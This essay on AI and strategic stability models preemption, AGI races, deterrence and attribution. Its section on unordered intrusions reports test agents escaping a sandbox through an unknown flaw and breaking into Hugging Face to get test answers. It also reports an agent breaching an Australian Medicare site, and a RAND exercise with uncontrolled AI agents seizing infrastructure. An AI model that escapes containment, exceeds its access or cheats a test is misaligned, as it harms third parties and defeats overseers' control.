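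AI favours whoever already commands soldiers, officials and data centres. That is usually the state, but it could be a faction within it, and tools that protect the state from outsiders could help such a faction seize power. For example, a surveillance system that can detect a small group planning to release a pathogen can also identify officers who plan to resist an illegal order.

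## When does it pay a state to strike first?

A state gains by striking first if its rival will probably attack anyway and the first blow makes a large difference. It can also gain if it is about to become weaker relative to a rival that it can still defeat with tolerable losses. Governments have seldom struck first for either reason, and have usually held back when the rival could retaliate hard. AI could change this by making surprise attacks more effective or a rival's rise faster, or if leaders come to believe that it has done either.

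### Striking before an expected attack

The simplest model of preemption compares two losses. Let F be what a state loses if it strikes first, and S what it loses if the rival strikes first. Let r be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. If neither side attacks, the state loses nothing.

Striking costs F whether or not the rival was about to attack. Waiting costs S with probability r, an average loss of r × S. The state therefore does better to strike when

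r > F/S

Suppose S is 100. If the rival could still retaliate heavily after a first strike, F might be 80, and the state should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. If a new weapon cuts F to 40, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A government that puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent would wait without the new weapon but strike with it, even though the rival's intentions are the same.

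This rule simplifies one in Schelling (1980), which weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from waiting by mistake. When F is 40, a state that attacks by mistake loses 40, because it starts a war that would not have happened. A state that waits by mistake loses 60 more than it would have by striking first. The state should therefore strike if the odds that the other side will attack are better than 40 to 60, which again means a probability above 0.4.

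A long crisis can push a state over the threshold even if the danger on any one day is small. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking each week, the chance that it has attacked passes 40 per cent in the tenth week and 80 per cent in the thirty-second. A state with a threshold of 0.4 that expected the crisis to last ten weeks would do best to strike at the start.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler made a similar comparison for the American and Soviet nuclear forces of the time and found no undue incentive for either side to strike first. They also warned that merely reducing the number of weapons could make a first strike more tempting. In the model, F is lower for the attacker when the other side's force is small and easy to destroy.

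### How fear feeds on itself

A government's estimate of r depends partly on how frightened it thinks its rival is. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted.

If both sides are fully informed, fear either adds nothing to the original risk of attack or makes an attack certain, instead of building up gradually. Suppose everyone knows that each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through madness or error. If both thresholds are higher than that, neither side has a reason to strike, and each knows this about the other, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. But if one side's chance of attacking is above the other's threshold, the threatened side will strike. Its rival can foresee this, so both attack at once.

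Rival governments that depend on imperfect warning systems can gradually become more afraid of each other. A system may miss a real attack or mistake a flock of birds for one. A government that demands less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but react to more false alarms. Greater fear of a surprise attack gives it a reason to demand less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and demands less evidence too.

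For example, suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent chance of attacking. For each percentage point of danger it sees in the other, it accepts an extra half a point of risk that it will attack on a false alarm. The chance rises from 10 per cent to 15, then to 17.5, and settles at 20. If each side instead accepts an extra 0.8 of a point, the chance climbs to 50 per cent. At that level, two states with thresholds of 80 per cent would still not choose to attack, but two states with thresholds of 40 per cent would.

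In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. A government that expected to lose its own missiles within minutes might not give its officers time to check.

Schelling concluded that a state can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because the enemy then has less reason to fire in haste.

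### Striking before a rival grows stronger

A state considering prevention has to compare what it would get over many years from fighting now and from waiting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed the standard models of this choice. In a simple version, two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, in every period. The model uses these quantities:

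- The whole prize is worth **1** in each period.
- **p** is the state's chance of winning a war now, which would give it the whole prize from then on.
- **c** is what the war costs the state, expressed as a loss in every period.
- **Δ** (delta) is how much its chance of winning will fall by the next period.
- **d** is the discount factor, which measures how much the state values the future. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today.

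A benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d) in total, or 10 when d is 0.9. Attacking now is therefore worth

(p − c)/(1 − d)

If the state waits, the most its rival can offer in this period is the whole prize. After that, the stronger rival has to give the state only what it could get by fighting in its weakened condition, or nothing if fighting would not be worthwhile. Waiting is worth at most

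1 + d × max(0, p − Δ − c)/(1 − d)

where "max" means the larger of the two amounts in the brackets. The following results assume that p is 0.6, Δ is 0.3 and d is 0.9.

| Cost of war, c | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

When the cost of war is 0.2, the state should attack even if the rival offers it everything for one period. When the cost is 0.7, it should accept its decline, because war would be worse than even a future in which the rival takes the whole prize. Nuclear weapons that would survive an attack make the cost of war very high, so they can discourage preventive attacks as well as preemptive ones.

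### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War is wasteful in this model, and both sides know it. Suppose each side loses 0.2 per period if they fight. If they fight now, the state can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per period, and its rival 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Any permanent deal that gave the state between 0.4 and 0.8 of the prize would leave both better off than a war.

The state cannot rely on such a deal, because after the balance shifts it could get only 0.1 per period by fighting. The rival could then cut the state's share to 0.1 without provoking a war. The rival may sincerely promise not to, but no court can enforce the promise, and a later government may not feel bound by it. This is called the commitment problem, and a rival can cause it by growing, even if it has no hostile plans.

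A slow decline allows bargains that a sudden one rules out. With a war cost of 0.2, a drop of more than about 7 percentage points in a single period makes attacking worthwhile. But if the same 30-point decline came in six steps of 5 points, the rival could compensate the state at each step. It would have to concede 85 per cent of the prize in the first period, and less later.

Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the main danger in the race to AGI is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. The model suggests that a faster shift in power is more dangerous. But it also assumes that both sides know how large the shift will be, so it leaves out the uncertainty that worries Kreps. A faster race would be safer only if reducing that uncertainty lowered the danger by more than the sudden shift in power raised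 it.

### When a strike only buys time

The calculation so far assumes that victory settles the matter for good. A raid on a reactor or a laboratory usually just sets the rival back. Suppose a successful strike secures the prize for n periods, after which the rival recovers and the state is left with the weak position it would have had anyway. The strike is then worth

[p(1 − dⁿ) − c + dⁿ(p − Δ − c)]/(1 − d)

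With the original numbers and a war cost of 0.2, a strike that gains two periods has a slightly negative value. A strike that gains five periods is worth about 1.0, compared with 1.9 for waiting. Striking becomes the better choice only if it gains at least nine periods.

Raiding a rival to delay it is more attractive if the state loses little by the raid. A loss of 0.2 in every period adds up to 2.0, but if the total loss is only 0.5, a delay of four periods is enough to justify the raid. The state may also be able to strike again when the rival recovers, or may hope that a friendlier government takes power in the meantime. But an attack can persuade the rival to work faster and hide its work better, which makes the next strike harder.

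### What states have done

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter classed only three of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

One reason for the small number is that striking first harms a state politically as well as militarily, and F should include both kinds of harm. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders were almost certain that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The head of the air force wanted to strike first, but the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, largely because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it seemed to have started the war. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days but received a large American airlift of weapons.

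The record also gives only partial support to the broader idea that wars are more common when attacking is easier. Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), called the evidence from Europe "decidedly mixed". In the idea's favour, the great powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons made conquest so dangerous, and neighbours have fought far more often than distant states. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so ease of attack may not be the main reason they fight more.

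In the 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later.

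The advisers had good reason to doubt that an attack would work. American intelligence expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium, so an air strike might have missed the plant that produced it. In the model's terms, p was uncertain, c was high and Δ was modest. Waiting also turned out better than the model's upper limit allows. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and China became a useful partner against the Soviet Union.

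The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, when its troops were fighting Chinese forces on the border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and the Americans made their disapproval known. By then China had a few nuclear weapons as well as an enormous army. The Soviet and Chinese governments opened talks instead.

Israel lost no aircraft when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq did not counterattack, partly because it was already at war with Iran. But Saddam Hussein then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which had made considerable progress when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to build one.

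**Iran in 2025.** Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, so the attack was preventive, although Israel called it preemptive. Israel had made the attack less risky in 2024 by crippling Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaging Iran's air defences. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel during the twelve-day war, far fewer than many Israelis had feared.

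An early American assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If a period in the model is a year, a two-year delay would not justify even the raid in the example that loses the attacker little. Israel's leaders may have expected a longer delay, planned to strike again if necessary, or considered an Iranian bomb so dangerous that any delay was worthwhile.

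The attackers in 1981 and 2025 expected to suffer little, while the governments that held back from attacking China expected to suffer a lot. This fits the model, but four cases cannot show that the expected harm decided what each government did, particularly since the governments also differed in how much danger they saw. No state has tried to destroy the whole arsenal of a nuclear-armed rival.

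### When both sides are racing

In these cases, one state watched another acquire something new. In a race to AGI, both states try to get ahead at once, and each has to decide how much danger to accept to move faster. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this choice for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to safety. One of them will develop AGI first and get a payoff of A, and the other will get B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than 0.5. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm h from the extra risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

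Accelerating while the rival holds back raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and suffers h. If the rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer h anyway, so it gains by accelerating too. Acceleration is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > h

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. Each country's average result depends on the size of the shared harm.

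| What the countries do | Result if h is 10 | Result if h is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When h is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if they held back. When h is 30, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual acceleration can also last, because a country that slowed down alone would get 10 instead of 30.

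*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, a game that has two stable outcomes. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, or either can settle for catching a hare alone. Each will join the stag hunt only if confident that the other will too. When h is 30, the game between the countries has the same structure, so their main problem is trust.

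We can work out from the table how much trust they need. When h is 30, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below one in three. If h were 200, it should hold back unless it thought that chance was above 90 per cent. As with preemption, a country that cannot see what its rival is doing may act on fear, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential to any agreement.

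The model assumes that both countries suffer the full harm if either accelerates, even if the careful country wins and builds the safer system. This may make restraint look harder than it is. If the harm instead occurred only when an accelerating country won, a careful country facing an accelerating rival would have a 25 per cent chance of preventing the harm by winning. Holding back would then be the better choice, even against such a rival, once h exceeded 80. A government that feared a catastrophe might then slow down without waiting for an agreement, though it would probably lose the race.

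Abraham and colleagues also consider a race between two countries with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. They can agree to hold back, and that if either breaks the agreement, both will accelerate from then on.

Suppose h is 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. In every round without AGI, each country earns 5 if both hold back and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it is worth 83.5. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 65.5. Restraint is easier while AGI seems distant, because the countries have more future cooperation to lose. An agreement reached early could therefore break down as AGI approaches.

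In the model, the two countries are identical, agree about the risks, and cannot attack each other. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may disagree about the risks, and that a country might do better by letting its rival go first and copying the result.

### When the racers can sabotage each other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) added that possibility in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, which the countries play once, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do.

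Suppose two countries each gain 3 if they leave each other alone and 2 if both commit sabotage, while a lone saboteur gains 4 and its victim gains 1. Whatever its rival does, a country gains 1 more by committing sabotage. So both commit sabotage, although both would be better off if neither did.

Root then introduced repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and each made the competition less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition could support cooperation. Repetition helps if an attacked country can punish the attacker later. It helps much less if falling behind in one round leaves a country too weak to respond in the next. That risk is also why a declining state may prefer to fight early.

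In Root's last game, both countries also face growing dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others, which could make it worthwhile to cooperate on limiting that spread. Suppose that any sabotage makes the race more reckless and leaves both countries 2 worse off. In the example, a lone saboteur then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual sabotage, because a country that stopped alone would get −1 instead of 0.

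Shared danger encourages restraint here because sabotage makes the danger worse. But a government might believe that its rival's project threatens everyone and that sabotage would make the world safer. It would then have more reason to attack the more seriously it took the danger.

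## Can states deter small groups, or must they strike them first?

States can deter many small groups, mostly by pressuring the people and governments that help them and by making attacks likely to fail. Striking first is a poor substitute, because a government that cannot find a group to punish usually cannot find it to strike first either. AI can make the culprit harder to identify, which could lead one state to blame and attack another. In 2026, AI agents broke into a company and a government website without anyone telling them to.

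### What punishment needs

Punishment needs a known attacker who has something to lose and is within reach, and each kind of small group presents a different difficulty.

| Group | Can the state identify it? | What does it have to lose? | Can the state reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | Often, since many claim their attacks | Their cause, more than their lives | Only after finding them |
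| Criminal gang | Sometimes, after a long investigation | Money and liberty | Not if a foreign government shelters it |
| Proxy of a state | Yes, but the sponsor denies the link | The sponsor's support | Through the sponsor, at the risk of war |
| Company | Usually | Money, staff and the right to operate | Yes, through the courts |
| Faction in a government | Perhaps only once a coup begins | Office and liberty | Only if the coup fails |

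Russia does not extradite its citizens, so hackers there have little to fear from an American indictment while they stay in the country and their own government leaves them alone. Coup plotters who succeed take over the courts that would have tried them, so the threat of prison deters them only to the extent that they expect to fail.

### What still deters terrorists

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that governments can deter many terrorist groups and much of the network behind them. Threats may not deter a suicide bomber, but a large attack also needs financiers, suppliers and organisers, who are often less committed and have property and liberty to lose. The paper was a response to the many American officials and scholars who gave up on deterring terrorists after September 11, considering them irrational, ready to die or impossible to find.

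State sponsors are easier to find than terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva expect a powerful state that is attacked to retaliate more severely the larger the attack, so a government might risk helping with a small bombing but not with a weapon that could kill thousands.

Threats work best early in a plot, when success is still unlikely. Even people who would die for an attack that is sure to succeed may not want to spend years on one that will probably fail. Suppose a supplier values a successful attack at 100 and thinks at the start that the plot has a 5 per cent chance of working. Helping is worth 5 on average, so a 10 per cent chance of a punishment worth −60, an average loss of 6, is enough to deter the supplier. On the eve of the attack, when the chance of success is 80 per cent, helping is worth 80, and even certain punishment would not be enough.

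AI could weaken this kind of deterrence by making success look more likely from the start. If an AI adviser raises a supplier's estimate of the chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent, the police would have to catch more than a third of such suppliers, rather than about one in twelve, to deter them. AI may also replace some of the helpers whom states find easiest to frighten.

Governments can also deter a group by threatening its cause. Trager and Zagorcheva give the example of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was then fighting for self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its aims, and it stood to lose those gains if it helped al-Qaeda. The front made peace with the Philippine government in 2014. This approach works only on groups that want something a government can give, so it would not deter a cult hoping for the end of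 the world.

*Deterrence by denial* includes guards and locks, but in *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011) it also includes limiting the damage an attack does, so that the attackers gain less from it. The article also recommends challenging the religious or political arguments for violence, which may make a group fear losing its supporters. A state can use these methods without knowing who is planning an attack.

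The success of deterrence is hard to measure because, when an attack does not happen, the group may have feared punishment, lacked the skill or never intended to attack. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying after repeated failures, which shows that fear of failure does not stop every group.

### How doubts about deterrence lead to early force

A government that believes threats are useless can only defend itself or attack first. *Deterring Terrorists* (Bar, 2008) reports that the conventional wisdom in Israel was long that terrorists could not be deterred, and that the country should rely on prevention, disruption and offensive action.

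The United States made a similar argument into official doctrine in September 2002. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of that year's National Security Strategy, President George W. Bush's administration argued that traditional deterrence would fail against terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no state to lose. Lawyers had usually accepted a preemptive attack as lawful only after armies visibly mobilised. The administration expected no such warning from terrorists, so it wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the enemy's attack.

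This reasoning resembles the threshold for preemption, under which even a small chance of attack seems to justify striking if waiting could mean losing a city. But applying that rule still requires estimating the chance. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted that the policy assumed hostile states, and perhaps groups, already had such weapons and meant to use them. A government that assumes this can call almost any hostile programme an imminent threat. The administration did say that it would not use force in every case and that no country should use preemption as a pretext for aggression.

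The doctrine also did not solve the problem of finding terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that force is ineffective against those whom nobody can find. States are much easier to find, and the White House argued that the overlap between states that sponsored terrorism and those that sought weapons of mass destruction compelled it to act. The American broadcaster PBS (2002) reported that the new doctrine would support the campaign for military action against Saddam Hussein.

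The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Their inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The American commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on attacks against the United States. The war also helped Islamic State, one of the strongest terrorist groups, to emerge from an al-Qaeda branch that grew in Iraq during the occupation.

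A government worried about AI could make the same substitution. It might not know which group was using an open-weight model to plan an attack, but it would know which foreign laboratory had released the model. Bombing the laboratory would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Force on another state's soil

Even a state that has found the right group may have to attack it inside a country that has done nothing wrong. In 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that such an attack was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant" and "overwhelming". His words became the classic legal test for preemption.

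Some governments now claim a right to use force against a group in another state when that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group from attacking them. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Supporters say a state should not have to endure attacks because another state cannot police its own territory. Critics object that the state using force decides for itself whether the other has done enough, and that weak countries will bear most of the consequences.

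The International Court of Justice has not settled whether a state may respond with force to large-scale attacks by irregular forces acting on their own. It left the question open in 2005, when it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence for its operations in Congo because Uganda had not shown that Congo was responsible for the rebels' attacks.

Cyberattacks make the "unwilling or unable" test harder to apply. An attacker can rent servers in several countries or route the attack through other people's computers without their knowledge. A government that has not noticed the attack can hardly be called unwilling to stop it, and it may be able to do so within hours of being told.

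### When a third party's attack starts a war

In a *catalytic war*, a third party's attack causes two states to fight each other. Cold War strategists worried that a smaller country might set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, perhaps on purpose. A small group can also set off such a war. In December 2001, gunmen attacked India's parliament, and India blamed groups based in Pakistan. The two nuclear-armed countries sent about a million troops to their border and kept them there for most of the following year.

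In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. A militant group claimed responsibility, then withdrew the claim and said hackers had posted it. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. Two weeks later India launched missiles at Pakistani territory, and the countries fought for four days.

AI can produce convincing recordings, documents and computer code that point to the wrong culprit. Attackers have also planted false evidence without AI. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics and left clues suggesting that North Korea was responsible, though researchers exposed the forgery within weeks.

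As forgery gets easier, governments should put less trust in clues found in an attacker's code. Suppose a government initially thinks a rival is as likely to be guilty of an attack as innocent. It then finds code that would appear in 90 per cent of the rival's attacks and 10 per cent of other people's, which raises the chance of guilt to 90 per cent. If AI makes the code so easy to imitate that it appears in 60 per cent of other people's attacks, the same discovery raises the chance only to 60 per cent. A government that has not noticed the change will still be 90 per cent sure, and so will overestimate the chance that its rival is guilty.

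A fast attack gives leaders less time to investigate before they feel they must respond. AI also speeds up investigations, but finding out who sent an intruder is often harder than finding out what the intruder did.

A state can blame the wrong attacker even when no one has forged evidence. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. With AI, people like them may be able to carry out attacks that seem to need a state's resources.

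The United States has also made it more dangerous to mistake a state's proxy for an ordinary criminal group. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum of August 2026 directed officials to set up a programme in which private companies, under government control, would attack foreign cybercriminals' computers. The programme may treat a group as an ordinary criminal target unless intelligence agencies can clearly show that it has links to a foreign government. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill people or to count as a use of force. But the better a foreign government hides its links to a proxy, the more likely an American company is to attack that proxy, and the foreign government may take this as an American attack on itself.

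### What participants did in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND tested how Americans might respond to an attack by an unknown attacker. The exercises used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government leaders and staff, and the rest were policy analysts.

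At the start of the scenario, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. Their goals are unknown.

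During the first stage, the participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| AI agents outside human control | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading |

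The participants saw that they could not do all of this at once. If the United States mobilised against China and later discovered that AI agents were responsible, it would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed. Uncertainty about further attacks made the participants favour more aggressive action, even though they did not know whom to act against.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have entered. They wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis, and a way to tell whether an attack was an accident.

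Smith and colleagues designed the scenario so that nobody knew the culprit at first, so participants were likely to call attribution important. No one played the Chinese government, so the exercises cannot show how China would have reacted to an American mobilisation. They do show that people with government experience would consider opposite policies towards a nuclear-armed rival based on an uncertain judgement about who was responsible.

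### Intrusions that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI system had broken into its network. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company still didn't know which model the attacker had used, and it had reported the attack to the police.

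Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with some safeguards disabled, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

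An earlier intrusion took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the responsible Australian agency until 10 September. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for public tips, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, three months after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

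### Whom should a state hold responsible?

Threatening AI agents would achieve little, since they have no money or liberty to lose. But punishing the company that runs them can give it a reason to contain them and report escapes quickly.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general wants a court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The law is unsettled, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent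 very differently.

Whether a state is responsible to other states for an AI agent's actions depends on who was running the agent. A state is responsible for what its own armed forces and agencies do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this rule to AI: if a military cyber command uses an autonomous system, the state is responsible even though a machine chose the target. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does unless it directed the company's actions or later adopted them as its own. But it must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states.

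That duty may be stricter when the harm is foreseeable. *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes foreseeability as one test of whether a state's conduct is closely enough connected to the harm. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Now that such incidents are public, the US government would find it harder to argue that another was unforeseeable.

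None of these rules would help much if the agent's user were unknown and anybody could download the model. The victim would then face the same attribution problem as with a human attacker.

### How a rival might read an accident

Suppose that during a military confrontation over Taiwan, OpenAI's agents had decided that the answers were on a Chinese government server. Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of agents using stolen passwords and previously unknown flaws. If they had traced the agents to OpenAI, they would have known that the company had agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. If the United States had said that a private company had made a mistake, it would have sounded like a cover story.

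The US government might not have been able to give that explanation in time. OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents were doing, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews (2026). If the American president had denied the attack during that week, the denial would have been sincere but false, and China would have had less reason to believe the next one.

The agents' behaviour would not have revealed their purpose. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping what it could do. A spy preparing to sabotage a network later might behave the same way. In Australia, the agent created a small test file on the server and read it back, which investigators could also have taken for preparation for sabotage.

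Governments have usually responded to intrusions with sanctions, criminal charges or hacking of their own, so an AI agent that accidentally entered a statistics website would be unlikely to start a war. The risk would be greater if it entered a system that a government relied on to detect or answer a nuclear attack. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists accidental escalation from a cyber operation to a nuclear crisis as an unlikely danger that deserves serious attention.

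## Does AI make a nuclear first strike more tempting?

AI is unlikely to make any government confident that it could disarm a major nuclear rival. But it could help a first strike destroy more of the rival's weapons, though not all of them, and that matters most in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. AI is therefore more likely to contribute to a strike launched out of fear than to one planned in advance.

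### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

A disarming first strike has to stop almost every weapon, because a single missile submarine can destroy dozens of cities. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each outcome is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
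|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

A weakness shared by all of a state's weapons can make a first strike more likely to succeed. Suppose every weapon needs an order sent through one command network, and a cyberattack has a 90 per cent chance of disabling that network for long enough to prevent any retaliation. If the cyberattack fails, the attacker still has a 37 per cent chance of destroying every weapon. The cyberattack therefore raises the chance of escaping retaliation from 37 per cent to about 94 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), without any improvement in the attacker's bombs.

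The attacker's plan can have a shared weakness too. A single software fault or leak might ruin the attack on every weapon at once, and the attacker would then face 100 weapons instead of one or two.

### Finding submarines

Radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, which is hard because the ocean is vast and noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

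Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI might help find submarines through sensor fusion. Software could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for slight wakes on the surface.

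Suppose a submarine is in one of 10,000 equal patches of sea, and each of three instruments gives a signal that is ten times as likely over a submarine as over empty water. One signal from a patch raises the chance that the submarine is there from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Signals from all three raise it to about 1 in 11, which is high enough to justify sending an aircraft to look.

A navy can make its submarines harder to track by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or by jamming the enemy's sensors. Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly near home, where their own forces can protect them. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, passes on a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

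Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of water to reach the open Atlantic.

Small fleets are also more exposed than large ones. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on submarines, and it usually keeps just one of these on patrol. An attacker that could follow that submarine 90 per cent of the time, and destroy the others in port, would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of disarming Britain. If four submarines were at sea and the attacker could follow each one 90 per cent of the time, its chance would be 66 per cent.

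### Finding mobile launchers

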